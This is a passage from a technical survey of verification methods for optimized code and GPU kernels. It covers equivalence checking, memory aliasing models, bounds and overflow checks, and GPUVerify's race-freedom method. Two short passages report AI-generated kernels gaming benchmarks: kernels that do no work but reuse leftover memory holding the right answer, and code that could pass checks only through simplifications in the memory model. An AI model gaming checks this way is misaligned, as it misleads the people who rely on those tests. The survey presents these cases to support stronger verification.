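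Their main experiment used 28 functions from TSVC. For each one, they compared lightly optimized code from the gcc compiler with heavily optimized code from gcc and from clang. They proved 55 of the 56 pairs equivalent, and the other timed out. They had replaced floating-point numbers with integers, declared that different arrays do not overlap, and left out functions with two-dimensional arrays or reordered loops. The median proof took 45 hours of processor time, which cost only about 45 cents on rented machines.

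They also proved the hand-optimized `strlen` in the GNU C Library equivalent to a simple loop. `strlen` finds the length of a text by searching for the zero byte that ends it. The optimized version checks one character at a time until it reaches an address divisible by 8, then reads eight at a time. The number of iterations in each loop depends on the address and the text, but the proof took only 3.3 minutes. The optimized version can read a few bytes past the end of the text. This is harmless on the processors in question, and the model does not include memory faults caused by reading.

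### Searching with counterexamples

A method based on test runs can pair only the paths that the tests take. *Counterexample-Guided Correlation Algorithm for Translation Validation* (Gupta, Rose and Bansal, 2020) describes a TSVC function whose loop takes one of three branches in each iteration. After vectorization, one iteration of the candidate does the work of four iterations of the reference, so it corresponds to 3⁴ = 81 paths through the reference. If it did the work of eight, the tests would have to cover 6,561 paths. None of the 28 functions in the earlier experiment had branches inside the loop body.

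The checker Counter needs no test runs. It builds the product program one pair of paths at a time and can treat all 81 paths as a single group. But a small function with two nested loops has about 10¹⁴ possible product programs, and trying them all at one second each would take millions of years.

Counter uses the solver's counterexamples to narrow its search. When the solver refutes a proposed invariant, it returns a concrete state of each program. Counter runs these states along each possible pairing and drops those on which the two programs do not take matching paths. It ranks the rest by how many variables remain related and extends the highest-ranked first. In most cases, its first choice at each step was correct. Without the counterexamples, the search ran out of time or memory on 39 of the 219 pairs that Counter proved equivalent.

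| Checker | Program pairs | Proved equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Churchill and colleagues | 28 TSVC functions, two compilers | 55 of 56 |
| Gupta and colleagues | The same 28 functions, three newer compilers | 80 of 84 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Other vectorized TSVC functions | 85 of 118 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Selected loop patterns | 54 of 54 |

Gupta and colleagues got the perfect score in the last row after leaving out five variants in which the compilers had reordered an unbounded number of memory writes. The same kind of reordering caused most of the failures in the other rows. Three of the four failures on the original 28 functions occurred because newer compilers split or swapped the loops, and the 2019 checker cannot prove those three pairs either. On the other TSVC functions, more aggressive optimization led to more failures. Intel's compiler vectorized 60 of them, about twice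 as many as either of its competitors, and Counter failed on 22 of those, compared with 11 of the 58 pairs from the other two compilers.

### Invariants from language models

Language models can suggest invariants too. In *Quokka* (2025), a model proposes a loop invariant, and a conventional verifier checks whether it is true and whether it helps prove the target property. True invariants are easy to find but may not help with the proof. In the sum above, i ≤ n is true at every loop test but does not constrain t. An evaluation of nine models showed clear differences between them and much room for improvement on hard cases. Quokka works on single programs, but a product program is a single program too, so the same method could in principle supply relational invariants.

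*Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) describes a method that gives the model more guidance by pointing out specific mistakes in its reasoning. *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (2025) examines how well models write invariants and repair faulty ones. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (2026) is closer to equivalence checking because it deals with regression verification, which compares a new version of a program with the old one. It uses a language model to infer contracts, which state what a function requires and guarantees.

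A verifier that checks each proposal catches the model's mistakes, as Lean does for Trivet. If the model itself decides whether two programs are equivalent, that check is gone, and even a correct answer comes without a proof. *EquiBench* (2025) tests models on this task to measure how well they reason about code.

### Why reordered loops defeat alignment

Suppose the reference adds 1 to every entry of a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, row by row, and the candidate does the same column by column. This change is called loop interchange. After 1,000 steps, the reference has finished the first row and the candidate has finished the first column. The top-left entry is the only one both have updated, so the two matrices differ in 1,998 places. This number grows without limit as the matrix gets larger.

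Churchill and colleagues use invariants that can express only that two memories agree everywhere outside a fixed, finite set of locations. In this example, the memories agree in that way only near the beginning and the end. No bounded number of steps connects those points, so the checker cannot get from one to the other in a single induction step. An invariant for the middle would have to specify which program has already updated the entry at each row and column. Churchill and colleagues suggest learning such general invariants to get around the limitation.

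Tiling causes the same problem. A tiled program divides a matrix into small blocks and finishes each block before starting the next, so that the data it needs stays in fast memory. GPU kernels depend on tiling, and each thread block typically computes one tile of the output. Merging two loops into one (loop fusion) or splitting one loop into two (loop fission) can also reorder an unbounded number of writes.

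With sums, it matters how far the program moves the additions. A vectorized sum of integers might keep four running totals and add four numbers in each iteration. After every four iterations of the reference, the reference's single total equals the sum of those four totals, which is an ordinary linear invariant. Churchill and colleagues proved equivalence for an integer sum from TSVC that both compilers had vectorized.

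Suppose the candidate adds the first half of the array to p and the second half to q within the same loop, and returns p + q. During the first half of the reference's run, its total equals p, but q already contains numbers that the reference has not read yet. To relate the two programs, an invariant has to express q as the sum of the elements from the middle of the array up to the candidate's current position in the second half. No linear equation between a fixed number of variables can express this. The block sum from the first section also combines distant elements, but it has exactly 256 inputs, so a checker can write out all the terms and needs no invariant.

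Alignment also fails when the number of steps to be paired depends on the input. In an example from Churchill and colleagues, the reference has an inner loop that adds 1 to a counter m times, and the candidate replaces the loop with a single addition of m. One step of the candidate corresponds to m steps of the reference, so no finite list of paired paths covers every m. Their checker can prove the two programs equivalent for every number of outer iterations if the user restricts m to a few constants.

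Churchill and colleagues note that other methods can usually handle interchange, tiling and fusion, but only for affine programs, in which loop bounds and array indices are linear expressions of the loop counters. An access such as `a[b[i]]`, where one array supplies the index for another, is not affine. One such method also requires constant loop bounds. It records every operation each program performs and rewrites the two records until they match.

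## Aliasing, addresses and uninitialized memory

A variable such as `x` has one name, so a checker can find every place where a program changes it. A program reaches a memory cell, which has no fixed name, through a pointer or an array index, and two different expressions may refer to the same cell. This is called aliasing, and because of it a checker often cannot determine from the code alone which earlier write a later read depends on.

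### Memory as an array

In a solver formula, memory is an array that maps each address to a value. Each assignment to a variable creates a fresh name, and in the same way each store creates a fresh array. If m₀ is the memory at the start, storing the value v at address p gives an array m₁ that equals m₀ everywhere except at p. A later load from address q then returns

m₁[q] = if q = p then v else m₀[q].

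Each additional store adds an address comparison, so a load that follows a hundred stores may need a hundred comparisons. The checker can resolve these immediately if the addresses are known numbers, but if they are variables, the solver has to allow for the addresses being equal or different.

The following C functions look interchangeable:

```
void reference(int *p, int *q) {
    *p += *q;
    *p += *q;
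}

void candidate(int *p, int *q) {
    *p += 2 * *q;
}
```

If p's cell holds 10 and q's cell holds 1, both functions leave 12 in p's cell. If both pointers point to the same cell and it holds 1, the reference first changes it to 2 and then adds 2 to it, which gives 4. The candidate adds 2 to 1 and gets 3.

To see this in the formula, let a be m₀[p] and b be m₀[q]. After the reference's first line, p's cell holds a + b. The second line loads q's cell again, so the final value is

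(a + b) + (if p = q then a + b else b).

The candidate computes a + 2b. The two programs agree if p ≠ q. If p = q, then a = b, so the candidate gives 3a and the other program gives 4a, which differ unless a is zero. The solver therefore returns a counterexample such as p = q and a = 1. A differential test would probably miss it, because test code normally allocates a separate buffer for each argument.

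Two pointers are either equal or different, which makes two cases. Three pointers have five cases: all different, all equal, or exactly one of the three pairs equal. The number of cases for n pointers is the nth Bell number, which is 15 for four pointers, 52 for five and 115,975 for ten. The cases for ten pointers come from only 45 pairwise comparisons. A solver doesn't have to check the cases one at a time, but the search can still take very long.

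This count assumes that two cells either coincide or are separate. But memory consists of bytes, and an `int` usually takes four. Two four-byte accesses can overlap in seven ways, only one of which is an exact match. C rules out the other six by not allowing misaligned `int` accesses, but partial overlap is still possible when code mixes access sizes. For example, kernels often load 16 bytes in one instruction and then write individual two-byte numbers.

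### Ruling out overlap

The user can have the checker assume that pointers don't alias. In C, a programmer can use the keyword `restrict` (`__restrict__` in CUDA) to promise that if a function changes data through one pointer, it reaches that data only through that pointer. For the example above, the checker adds p ≠ q to the conditions on the input, and the solver returns "unsat". *Model2Kernel* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows a normalization kernel from the inference system vLLM that marks all three of its tensor pointers this way. The compiler relies on the promise without checking it, so a proof based on it doesn't cover a caller that passes the same buffer twice.

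A program can also test for overlap before it launches the kernel. Two buffers are separate if one ends before the other starts, so the test needs only two comparisons. *KernelArmor* (Chatterjee, Ibn Zaid and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks CUDA kernels for memory and thread errors. A coding agent given the system's reports added an overlap check between input and output as one of its fixes, and the check caused no measurable slowdown.

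Many checkers give each buffer its own array instead. A pointer then consists of a buffer and an offset, and pointer arithmetic changes only the offset. A store to one buffer cannot affect a load from another, so the formula doesn't need to compare their addresses. He and colleagues model tensors this way, arguing that the inference system allocates them, so a kernel's programmer cannot rely on their relative positions. But PyTorch allows two tensors to be views of the same storage. The slices `x[0:100]` and `x[50:150]` share fifty elements, and a checker that gives each slice its own array will miss any error the overlap causes.

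### Alive2's memory model

*An SMT Encoding of LLVM's Memory Model for Bounded Translation Validation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) extended Alive2, the checker for LLVM, to handle memory. Alive2 uses one array for each block, where a block is a single allocation such as a global variable, a local array or the result of one call to `malloc`. Because Alive2 has already unrolled the loops, it can bound the number of blocks by counting the instructions that create or return pointers. For example, a function that receives a pointer p, allocates q and gets r from another function needs four blocks, one for each pointer and one for everything else that the other function can reach. Three bits are enough to number them.

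One of these bits records whether the function allocated the block itself. Suppose a function allocates a cell, stores 42 in it, calls an unknown function and writes 37 through the pointer that call returns. It then returns the contents of its own cell. LLVM reduces the last step to `return 42` and removes the allocation. This is correct because the function never exposed the address of its cell, and other code may not guess it under the language rules. In the formula, the write of 37 can change only the arrays of outside blocks, so the solver doesn't have to check whether the two pointers alias.

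Because the numbers of unknown blocks are interchangeable, Alive2 can also consider fewer of them. If a function has one global variable in block 1 and two pointer arguments, Alive2 considers only blocks up to 2 for the first argument and up to 3 for the second. This still covers every aliasing pattern.

Real programs contain far less aliasing than the Bell numbers allow. Lee and colleagues measured it in five C programs, including the database SQLite. Half of the pointers could refer to only one block and about 80% to at most three, although the median function had between 7 and 13 blocks, depending on the program. For more than 96% of the pointers, Alive2 could determine whether they pointed to the function's own blocks or to outside ones.

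On LLVM's unit tests, Alive2 found 21 new bugs in memory optimizations. In one, the original code copied eight bytes from one of two places, and the optimized code copied only four. Results were weaker on the five C programs, where Lee and colleagues compared about 24,000 pairs of functions from before and after an optimization. They unrolled every loop once and limited each pair to one minute and 1 GB of memory. More than half of the pairs used features that Alive2 did not support. It proved a little under half of the others correct, found 79 incorrect, and ran out of time or memory on the rest. Liao and colleagues attribute such failures partly to large queries, because Alive2 encodes a whole function at once.

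The memory model left out some features, including atomic operations, which update a cell in one indivisible step. Many kernels use them to add up results from different thread blocks. The model also makes deliberate simplifications, such as putting a function's own blocks in one half of the address space and all outside blocks in the other, so it never considers some possible layouts. Lee and colleagues consider this acceptable because a compiler has limited reasoning power and is not malicious. That argument is weaker for code from an AI model trained on a speed reward, because training could favor programs that pass the check only through such a simplification.

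### Memory that nobody has set

A summation kernel in Vu and Tan's study adds its result to an uninitialized memory cell. The kernel comes from Triton-distributed, a library of kernels for multi-GPU work. The CPU program reserves the cell with `torch.empty`, which does not write to it. Each thread block then atomically adds its partial sum to the cell, so if the cell started at c, it ends at s + c, where s is the correct total.

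In a long run, PyTorch may reuse a cell that still holds an earlier result. If the kernel runs twice on the same data and gets the same cell both times, the second answer is 2s. Setting the cell to zero first would fix the error, but it adds a write, so a reward for speed is slightly higher for the version without it.

The checker can treat the unknown content c as one more input and search for values where s + c ≠ s, such as c = 1. Vu and Tan's checker gives every uninitialized cell a free variable like this, and for this kernel it reported a read of uninitialized memory. It stopped reporting this once they set the cell to zero.

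Alive2 fills a function's new memory blocks with a special value called poison. Any calculation that uses poison produces poison. A candidate that returns poison where the reference returns an ordinary number fails the refinement check. If the reference itself returns poison, the candidate may return anything.

A model can also exploit uninitialized memory to cheat. KernelBench's developers have documented kernels that do no work and reuse memory from the reference implementation, which may still hold the correct answer. If each output cell starts as a free variable c, such a kernel outputs c unchanged, and the solver can choose a value for c that differs from the reference's result.

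### Writes outside the output

The kernel in the same study that writes 4,032 values too many comes from flash-linear-attention, a library for fast attention layers. It computes the gradient of squared ReLU, the function max(0, x)², for training. Each thread block handles 4,096 elements, so block b writes to the positions

i = 4096·b + j, for j from 0 to 4095.

The kernel should skip every position i ≥ n, where n is the length of the output, but it lacks this check. For n = 64 and 32-bit numbers, the extra values would overwrite almost 16 KB of other data.

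The last block writes 4096·⌈n/4096⌉ − n elements too many. This excess is zero whenever n is a multiple of 4,096, so neither a test nor a proof at n = 8,192 would reveal the error.

Comparing the output tensors does not reveal the extra writes for any length, so the checker must also prove that every access has an offset of at least zero and less than the buffer size. In Alive2's model, an access outside a block is undefined behavior, so the kernel would fail the refinement check. Vu and Tan's checker records the address of every store. *Bounded Model Checking for LLVM* (2023) describes another way to check bounds, using "fat" pointers that carry data such as the size of the object they point to.

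The checker must also use the right size. Chatterjee and colleagues give an example in which a kernel loads a bias, a list of numbers to be added to its input, in groups of eight 16-bit values. If the bias is a one-element view of a larger buffer, the first load also reads seven unrelated numbers. The kernel never leaves the allocated buffer, so a tool that knows only the limits of the allocation reports no error. KernelArmor requires

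8·v + 7 < length of the bias,

where v is the number of the group. With v = 0 and a length of 1, this becomes 7 < 1 and the check fails. On a published set of 56 memory errors, KernelArmor detected all of them, while NVIDIA's compute-sanitizer detected 20.

### Addresses computed from thread numbers

Most kernels calculate their addresses from the block and thread numbers. In the block sum from the first section, thread t of block b reads `in[256 * b + t]`. When the launch settings are fixed, a checker can execute each thread separately with its actual numbers, so thread 5 of block 2 reads `in[517]`. Only the contents of the array remain symbolic, so the checker can determine which store each load depends on without considering different aliasing patterns. Vu and Tan's checker works this way.

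A checker can also leave b and t as variables and reason about all threads together. Two threads read the same element only if

256·b + t = 256·b′ + t′, with t and t′ both between 0 and 255.

Dividing both sides by 256 gives the same quotient and the same remainder, so b = b′ and t = t′. Every thread therefore reads a different element. A solver can prove this quickly because the formula multiplies variables only by constants.

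### Addresses that depend on data

Some kernels read addresses from their input. A gather operation, for example, computes `out[i] = x[idx[i]]`. Language models use it to look up the vector for each token (a word or part of a word). If `x` has 1,000 elements and the values in `idx` are unknown during checking, the formula for each output needs up to 1,000 alternatives.

The reverse operation, scatter, computes `out[idx[i]] = x[i]`. Ten writes with unknown indices have the same 115,975 possible aliasing patterns as ten pointers, and if two write to the same location, the result may depend on which thread writes last. Sorting has a similar problem because each number's place depends on how it compares with the others, and ten different numbers can start in any of 3,628,800 orders.

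Paged attention combines a gather with ordinary index arithmetic. While a language model writes a text, it keeps data about earlier tokens in a cache. The inference system divides this cache into pages that may lie anywhere in memory, and a table lists the pages that belong to each text. With 16 tokens per page, the data for token i is at position

16·table[⌊i/16⌋] + (i mod 16).

The kernel's code determines which entry of the table it reads, but the address depends on what that entry contains.

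Vu and Tan's checker rejects kernels whose addresses depend on symbolic data. The user can supply the indices as constants, for example one particular page table, but the proof then covers only those indices.

A more general proof needs a condition on the data. Chatterjee and colleagues found an AI-optimized kernel in which the array `cache_position` determines where each token's data is stored. Each thread block copies its cache entry and then sets the entry to zero. If the array is [0, 0], two blocks use the same entry, and one may clear it before the other reads it. The other block then copies zeros where the reference would return the original value. Both accesses are within bounds, and `restrict` does not exclude the overlap because both accesses go through the same pointer. This error cannot occur if all positions are different, but the kernel's code does not show whether callers guarantee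 that.

### Memory safety for variable shapes

A memory-safety check depends mainly on the addresses a kernel uses, and often not on what the kernel computes, so it is more practical to leave tensor shapes as variables. Model2Kernel (He et al.), later renamed M2K, does this to look for memory errors in the CUDA kernels that language models use. It uses variables for each tensor's size and dimensions, and also for the thread numbers, so one symbolic execution covers all threads.

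Some of these sizes are fixed in practice. To identify them, Model2Kernel runs the language model's Python code with different batch sizes and text lengths, using dummy kernels that only record their arguments, and checks which arguments change. In one DeepSeek model, each token has 7,168 numbers, while the number of tokens depends on the user. The symbolic execution then keeps the 7,168 constant and varies the number of tokens.

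The vLLM normalization kernel mentioned above starts one thread block per token and processes eight numbers at a time, which makes 7,168 / 8 = 896 groups per token. It computes the position of a group as

`blockIdx.x * 896 + idx`

in 32-bit arithmetic. For 19 texts of 128,000 tokens each, there are 2,432,000 blocks, and the product for the last one is about 2.18 billion. The largest signed 32-bit integer is about 2.15 billion, so the result wraps to a negative number and the kernel accesses memory outside the tensor. With 18 such texts it would still work. The input and the second tensor of the same size would take up about 70 GB in this example, so few users are likely to launch the kernel at that size.

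He et al. used Model2Kernel to analyze 173 kernels used by 120 models and found 353 previously unknown bugs, with nine false alarms. The bugs were 328 integer overflows and 25 out-of-bounds accesses. The number of overflows depends on the input sizes the checker allows, and Model2Kernel allows up to 1,000 texts of a million tokens each. But smaller memory errors also occur in practice, and users had reported 13 of the 20 fixed vLLM memory bugs that the study examined from production. Model2Kernel detected 15 of the 20. When a loop distributes work across threads, Model2Kernel analyzes the loop body only once, so it can miss errors that need several iterations.

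KernelArmor attempts full proofs of memory and thread safety. A language model writes the preconditions and loop invariants, and a conventional verifier, VerCors, checks the kernel against them. Chatterjee and colleagues applied it to 740 implementations of AI operations. It proved 84 of them safe (11.4%), reported possible bugs in 582 and was inconclusive for the other 74. Integer overflow and misaligned access were the main finding in 486 of the 582.

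Some of these overflows are easy to overlook. One pooling kernel computes `(int64_t)(b * C + c)`, which converts the result to 64 bits only after multiplying in 32 bits. With b = 65,536 and C = 32,768, the product is 2³¹, one more than a signed 32-bit integer can hold. If the caller never uses tensors this large, a precondition that limits their size makes the kernel safe. The 84 VerCors proofs also hold only for callers that meet the kernels' preconditions. Even then, a kernel may compute the wrong result, since one that fills its output with zeros can be memory-safe.

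## Race freedom and the GPUVerify method

The threads of a kernel can take their steps in many orders, or schedules. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three such threads in about 5.6 trillion. For a block of 256 such threads, the number of schedules has almost 6,000 digits. The loop methods from earlier sections treat a program as a single sequence of steps, so a checker can use them on a kernel only if one schedule can represent all the others.

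### Why one schedule can be enough

The argument for this has two premises:

1. Barriers are the only way in which threads synchronize.
2. The kernel has no data races.

Barriers divide a run into phases. In the block sum from the first section, the threads copy numbers to shared memory in the first phase, and each round of the loop is another phase. By the second premise, if one thread writes to a cell during a phase, no other thread reads or writes that cell in that phase. For example, in the round with k = 128, threads 0 to 127 write to cells 0 to 127, and each reads one of the cells from 128 to 255, which no thread changes.

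A thread that reads a cell therefore gets either the value from the start of the phase or a value it wrote itself. Neither depends on how far the other threads have got. Each thread then computes the same values and makes the same writes under every schedule, so memory has the same contents at the end of the phase. The next phase starts from that memory, so the same argument applies to it and to every later phase. Threads in different blocks share no barriers, so for them the whole launch counts as one phase.

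The second premise is a claim about every schedule, but a checker can test it without assuming it, by running a single schedule and recording every access. Suppose some schedule contains a race, and take the first two accesses that conflict. Up to that point, no thread has read anything that another thread wrote in the same phase, so both threads have done exactly what they would do under any other schedule. The checker will therefore find the same two accesses in the same phase. Collingbourne, Donaldson and colleagues proved a result of this kind for kernels that terminate, showing that running all threads in step and interleaving them freely either give identical results or both lead to an error.

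Atomic operations break the first premise. In this fragment, `atomicAdd` adds 1 to a shared counter and returns the old value:

```
int slot = atomicAdd(&count, 1);
out[slot] = t;
```

The hardware carries out the additions one after another, so they are not a data race. But whichever thread comes first gets slot 0, so with two threads the output can be (0, 1) or (1, 0). The warp exchange at the end of the block sum also passes values between threads without a barrier. Kernels for recent GPUs add asynchronous copies and more complicated barriers, which need their own checks, such as those in *SentryWard* (2026).

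### A kernel with a missing barrier

The following kernel should move every number in a buffer one place to the left. The CPU program launches it with one block of 256 threads on a buffer of 257 numbers.

```
__global__ void shift(int* buf) {
    int t = threadIdx.x;
    int next = buf[t + 1];
    buf[t] = next;
}
```

If the buffer starts with 10, 20, 30, the result should start with 20, 30. But if thread 1 finishes before thread 0 begins, thread 0 reads 30 from `buf[1]` and the result starts with 30, 30. If the threads ran one at a time from last to first, all 256 cells would end up with the number from the last cell of the buffer.

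A test can easily miss this race. The 32 threads of a warp usually read together before any of them writes, so an error appears only at the boundary between two warps, and only if the later warp writes before the earlier one reads. The kernel needs a barrier between the read and the write.

GPUVerify is a tool that looks for such races without running the kernel. A team from Imperial College London and Microsoft Research built it for kernels in CUDA and in OpenCL, a similar language that works on GPUs from several manufacturers. It rewrites the kernel as an ordinary sequential program in which just two threads take part. Their thread numbers, a and b, are variables. For `shift`, the program amounts to this:

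```
assume 0 <= a < 256,  0 <= b < 256,  a != b
log reads of buf[a + 1] and buf[b + 1]
next_a = any value;  next_b = any value
log writes to buf[a] and buf[b]
```

The two threads conflict if they write to the same cell (a = b) or if one reads the cell the other writes (a + 1 = b or b + 1 = a). The first line rules out a = b. For a + 1 = b, the solver returns a = 0 and b = 1, and GPUVerify reports a race between these two threads.

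With `__syncthreads()` between the read and the write, the reads belong to one phase and the writes to the next. GPUVerify empties its log at the barrier, so a conflict would then require a = b. The solver returns "unsat", and this one answer covers all 32,640 pairs of threads.

### Why an arbitrary pair of threads is enough

*GPUVerify* (Betts, Chong and colleagues, 2012) describes a first attempt that modeled every thread in a block. The formulas needed statements about all threads at once, which the solver handled badly. Tiny kernels took minutes, and large ones ran out of memory.

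Modelling only a pair of threads is enough because a race always involves exactly two threads. If threads 17 and 93 can race in the real kernel, the solver can choose a = 17 and b = 93. However, these two threads may read cells that other threads have written, and the rewritten program doesn't contain those other threads.

GPUVerify therefore assumes that the other threads could have written anything, and it can model this with either of two abstractions. The adversarial abstraction ignores the contents of shared memory, so every read returns an arbitrary value, as in the program above. The equality abstraction gives each of the two threads a copy of the memory and fills both copies with the same arbitrary contents at every barrier.

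Betts, Chong and colleagues (2014) prove in *The Design and Implementation of a Verification Technique for GPU Kernels* that both choices are sound. If a real run ends in a race between threads a and b, the two-thread program can model those two threads, with the "arbitrary" contents at each barrier chosen to match what the real memory held at that moment. It then takes the same steps and reaches the same race. So if GPUVerify can show that the two-thread program never fails, the real kernel never fails either. The two-thread program can fail even when the real kernel doesn't, because the arbitrary contents may include values that no real run produces.

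One kernel in the 2012 paper needs the equality abstraction. It computes which points in a network can reach each other, using a table `gr` of true and false entries with one thread per entry. In round k, the thread for row y and column x sets `gr[y][x]` to true if it is still false and both `gr[y][k]` and `gr[k][x]` are true. Many threads read column k during this round, so no thread may write to it. A thread at x = k would write to it only if `gr[y][k]` were both false and true. Under the adversarial abstraction, two reads of that entry can return different values, which causes a false alarm. Under the equality abstraction, which keeps a copy of the memory, both reads return the same value, so the write cannot happen.

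The adversarial abstraction is faster when it suffices. GPUVerify applies it array by array, keeping copies only of arrays whose contents may affect which branches the threads take.

Sometimes threads write the same value to the same cell, for example to set a flag to 1. This is a data race by definition, but the order of the writes doesn't affect the result. GPUVerify accepts such writes under the equality abstraction, which lets it compare the values. *Detecting Data Races on OpenCL Kernels with Symbolic Execution* (2013) proposes a broader definition, under which a kernel is race-free if its memory at each barrier doesn't depend on the order of execution.

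### Branches, logs and barriers

The two threads may take different branches, but a sequential program has only one current position. GPUVerify solves this with predicated execution, in which both threads go through every instruction and a condition switches its effect on or off. The line `if (t < k) s[t] += s[t + k]` from the block sum becomes:

```
p_a = (a < k);            p_b = (b < k)
if p_a: s[a] += s[a + k]; if p_b: s[b] += s[b + k]
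```

A loop continues as long as either thread still needs it, and a thread that has finished does nothing in the remaining iterations.

The log also has to work for loops, where a thread may write to any number of cells. GPUVerify records only one write per thread and array, which avoids formulas about whole sets of positions. At each write, the program may either store the new position in the log or leave the log unchanged, and the solver checks both possibilities. If any write conflicts with an access by the other thread, some run has that write in its log, and the check fails.

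GPUVerify can use the same pair of threads to detect barrier divergence, an error in which some threads of a block reach a barrier and others don't. For example, if the block sum's `__syncthreads()` is moved inside the branch `if (t < k)`, half the threads don't reach it when k = 128. According to NVIDIA's documentation, execution is then "likely to hang or produce unintended side effects". GPUVerify requires p_a = p_b at every barrier, and here the solver finds the counterexample a = 0 and b = 128.

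Divergence is less obvious in nested loops. Betts and colleagues wrote a kernel in which four threads repeatedly pass numbers around a ring, with a barrier in the inner loop. Thread 0 runs the outer loop four times with one inner iteration each. The other threads run it once with four inner iterations. Every thread reaches the barrier four times, so the kernel looks correct, and four moves should return each number to its starting position. The researchers ran the kernel on processors from NVIDIA, AMD, ARM and Intel, and each produced different final memory contents. On the NVIDIA GPU, the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 became 0, 1, 0, 1 because the other threads didn't wait for thread 0.

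GPUVerify makes the strictest assumption for each kind of error. It checks for divergence as if all threads in a block moved in step, and checks for races without assuming anything about their relative speed between barriers. A proof therefore holds for every warp size, but a kernel that relies on the 32 threads of a warp advancing together will fail the race check.

The rewritten program is in Boogie, an intermediate language for verification tools. Boogie's verifier turns the program and its assertions into formulas for an SMT solver. Boogie had no floating-point numbers, so GPUVerify treats floating-point operations as uninterpreted functions, as STOKE did with wide multiplication. This is rarely a problem for race checking, since few kernels compute addresses from floating-point values. Betts and colleagues found one false alarm caused by this in their 2012 experiments.

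### Guessing invariants with Houdini

Loops need invariants here for the same reason as in equivalence proofs. In the following loop, thread t of a block of 256 clears every 256th cell, starting with cell t:

```
for (int i = t; i < n; i += 256)
    a[i] = 0;
```

No two threads write to the same cell, but to prove it for every n, the checker needs a statement about all the cells that a thread has written so far. Programmers cannot be expected to supply such statements, so GPUVerify guesses them from patterns in the code. Suppose it guesses these three:

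1. i mod 256 = t.
2. If the thread has written to cell w, then w mod 256 = t.
3. If the thread has written to cell w, then w = t.

Houdini, the procedure from the section on loops, decides which guesses to keep. It first checks that all three hold when the loop starts, which they do because i = t and the thread has written nothing. It then assumes all three at the start of an arbitrary iteration and uses the solver to check whether they still hold at the end. The third fails when i = t + 256, so Houdini discards it and repeats the check with the other two. Both hold without the third, so Houdini keeps them. The second guess then proves the loop race-free, because different threads write to positions with different remainders.

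The second guess depends on the first. Without the first, the solver could start an iteration with any value of i, and Houdini would discard the second guess even though it is true. One missing guess can therefore make GPUVerify report a race in a correct kernel. A wrong guess doesn't cause this problem, because Houdini removes it.

In *Implementing and Evaluating Candidate-Based Invariant Generation*, Betts, Chong and colleagues (2016) describe the 19 rules that GPUVerify used by then to guess invariants. They worked out invariants for a few kernels by hand, looked for common patterns and turned these into automatic rules. One rule applies to matrix kernels, where a thread's position in memory combines its row, column and block. It uses division and remainders to split the position back into these parts. If the parts identify the thread, two different threads cannot have written to the same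 position.

### How many kernels GPUVerify could verify

For the 2012 evaluation, the team collected 163 kernels from AMD, NVIDIA and Microsoft samples and from a commercial benchmark, after excluding seven kernels with atomic operations and twelve that write to positions stored in another array. They tuned GPUVerify on 92 of the 163 and then ran it on the other 71, which none of them had seen. It verified 49 of these (69%) without help. Most of the test kernels were short, and 49 of the 71 had at most 30 lines.

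The later version, described in 2014, also checks for races between blocks. With better guessing of invariants and some written by hand, it verified the entire collection, which by then had 162 kernels.

The 2016 study used 383 kernels with loops from nine collections. Of these, 130 needed no invariants. GPUVerify verified none of the other 253 with its rules switched off and 231 (91%) with them switched on. The 91% does not measure unaided use on new code, because the developers had designed the rules on these same kernels and left their hand-written invariants switched on during the experiment. For 88 compiler-generated kernels, the compiler also supplied invariants, which GPUVerify then checked. The 69% from 2012 is a better estimate of how often the tool verifies an unfamiliar kernel without help, although the rules improved afterwards.

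Many proofs also held only for particular inputs. About 61% of the 383 kernels needed conditions on their arguments, most of them undocumented. The team often found these conditions by running the original application and recording the values it passed to the kernel. For one matrix kernel, this led them to require a height of 8. The kernel works for other heights, but the proof doesn't cover them.

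The extra guesses slowed processing. With a limit of 10 minutes per kernel, processing all 383 kernels took 233 minutes without the rules and 346 minutes with them. The kernels that finished within the limit took about 29 seconds each on average, and Houdini accounted for 74% of that time. GPUVerify verified one kernel within 10 minutes without any guesses, but could not verify it within 30 minutes with them. The team tried to eliminate false guesses sooner, for example by running the kernel on a few inputs. This made processing more than 90 times faster for some kernels, but the best combination of techniques made it only 1.27 times faster for the whole collection.

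When GPUVerify reports a race in a correct kernel, the usual cause is a missing loop invariant. It also found real races. Two kernels in widely used benchmark collections lacked a barrier, and in an image-processing example from NVIDIA's CUDA samples, two threads wrote to the same position. NVIDIA later corrected the example.

### What limited the method

In an account of his career, Donaldson (2026), one of GPUVerify's developers, says the tool handled most kernels from real benchmark collections. He thinks the main problem was that nobody could predict whether a proof would succeed, rather than the size of the kernels. When the guessed invariants were too weak for a proof, the tool reported a race, and the report looked just like one for a real bug.

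Solver performance was also unpredictable. Some kernels verified quickly and others very slowly, and switching solvers could make the slow ones fast and the fast ones slow. Even a change that simplified the rewritten program could make some proofs much slower, often for no apparent reason. The team contacted solver developers to find suitable settings, but had no guarantee that these would still work in the solver's next version.

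Donaldson attributes GPUVerify's success to the two-thread method, which suits kernels in particular, rather than to any general advance in verification. He later moved to randomized testing, and his group's first tool for this found more than 50 bugs in OpenCL compilers. Such bugs can introduce errors into a kernel even after a tool has verified its source code.

Donaldson is more hopeful about language models, which can propose invariants for a verifier to check, as they already do in KernelArmor. He also suggests that an AI agent could adjust solver settings and invariants when an update breaks a proof. He doubts that this removes the basic limits of automatic verification, since no model can reduce the number of states in a program.

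### Other race checkers

PUG, by Li and Gopalakrishnan (2010), came before GPUVerify and also reduces a kernel to two threads. It has only the adversarial abstraction, so it reports false races in kernels like the network example. Its check for barrier divergence is also weaker than GPUVerify's, since it requires only that all threads pass the same number of barriers. PUG can prove that races are absent, but Betts and colleagues found that it accepted small kernels with divergence errors like the one in the nested loops above.

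GKLEE executes a kernel with partly symbolic inputs. According to *GPURepair* (Joshi and Muduganti, 2020), it can give a concrete example of a bug it reports, so the user does not have to judge whether the report is real. GKLEE covers only the executions it explores, so a run that finds no bugs is closer to a thorough test than to a proof.

Faial, a more recent tool, reduces a kernel to its pattern of memory accesses and barriers and ignores the data values. It treats a loop counter as another unknown in the formula, so it avoids guessing invariants. Like GPUVerify, it can prove race freedom for any number of threads but can raise false alarms when an access depends on data. *GPUMC* (2025) describes a model checker that explores the possible executions of a kernel for a given grid of threads. It also covers the weaker memory rules of real GPUs. In tests on larger applications, it found the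 first race within six minutes each time.

### What GPUVerify cannot prove about values

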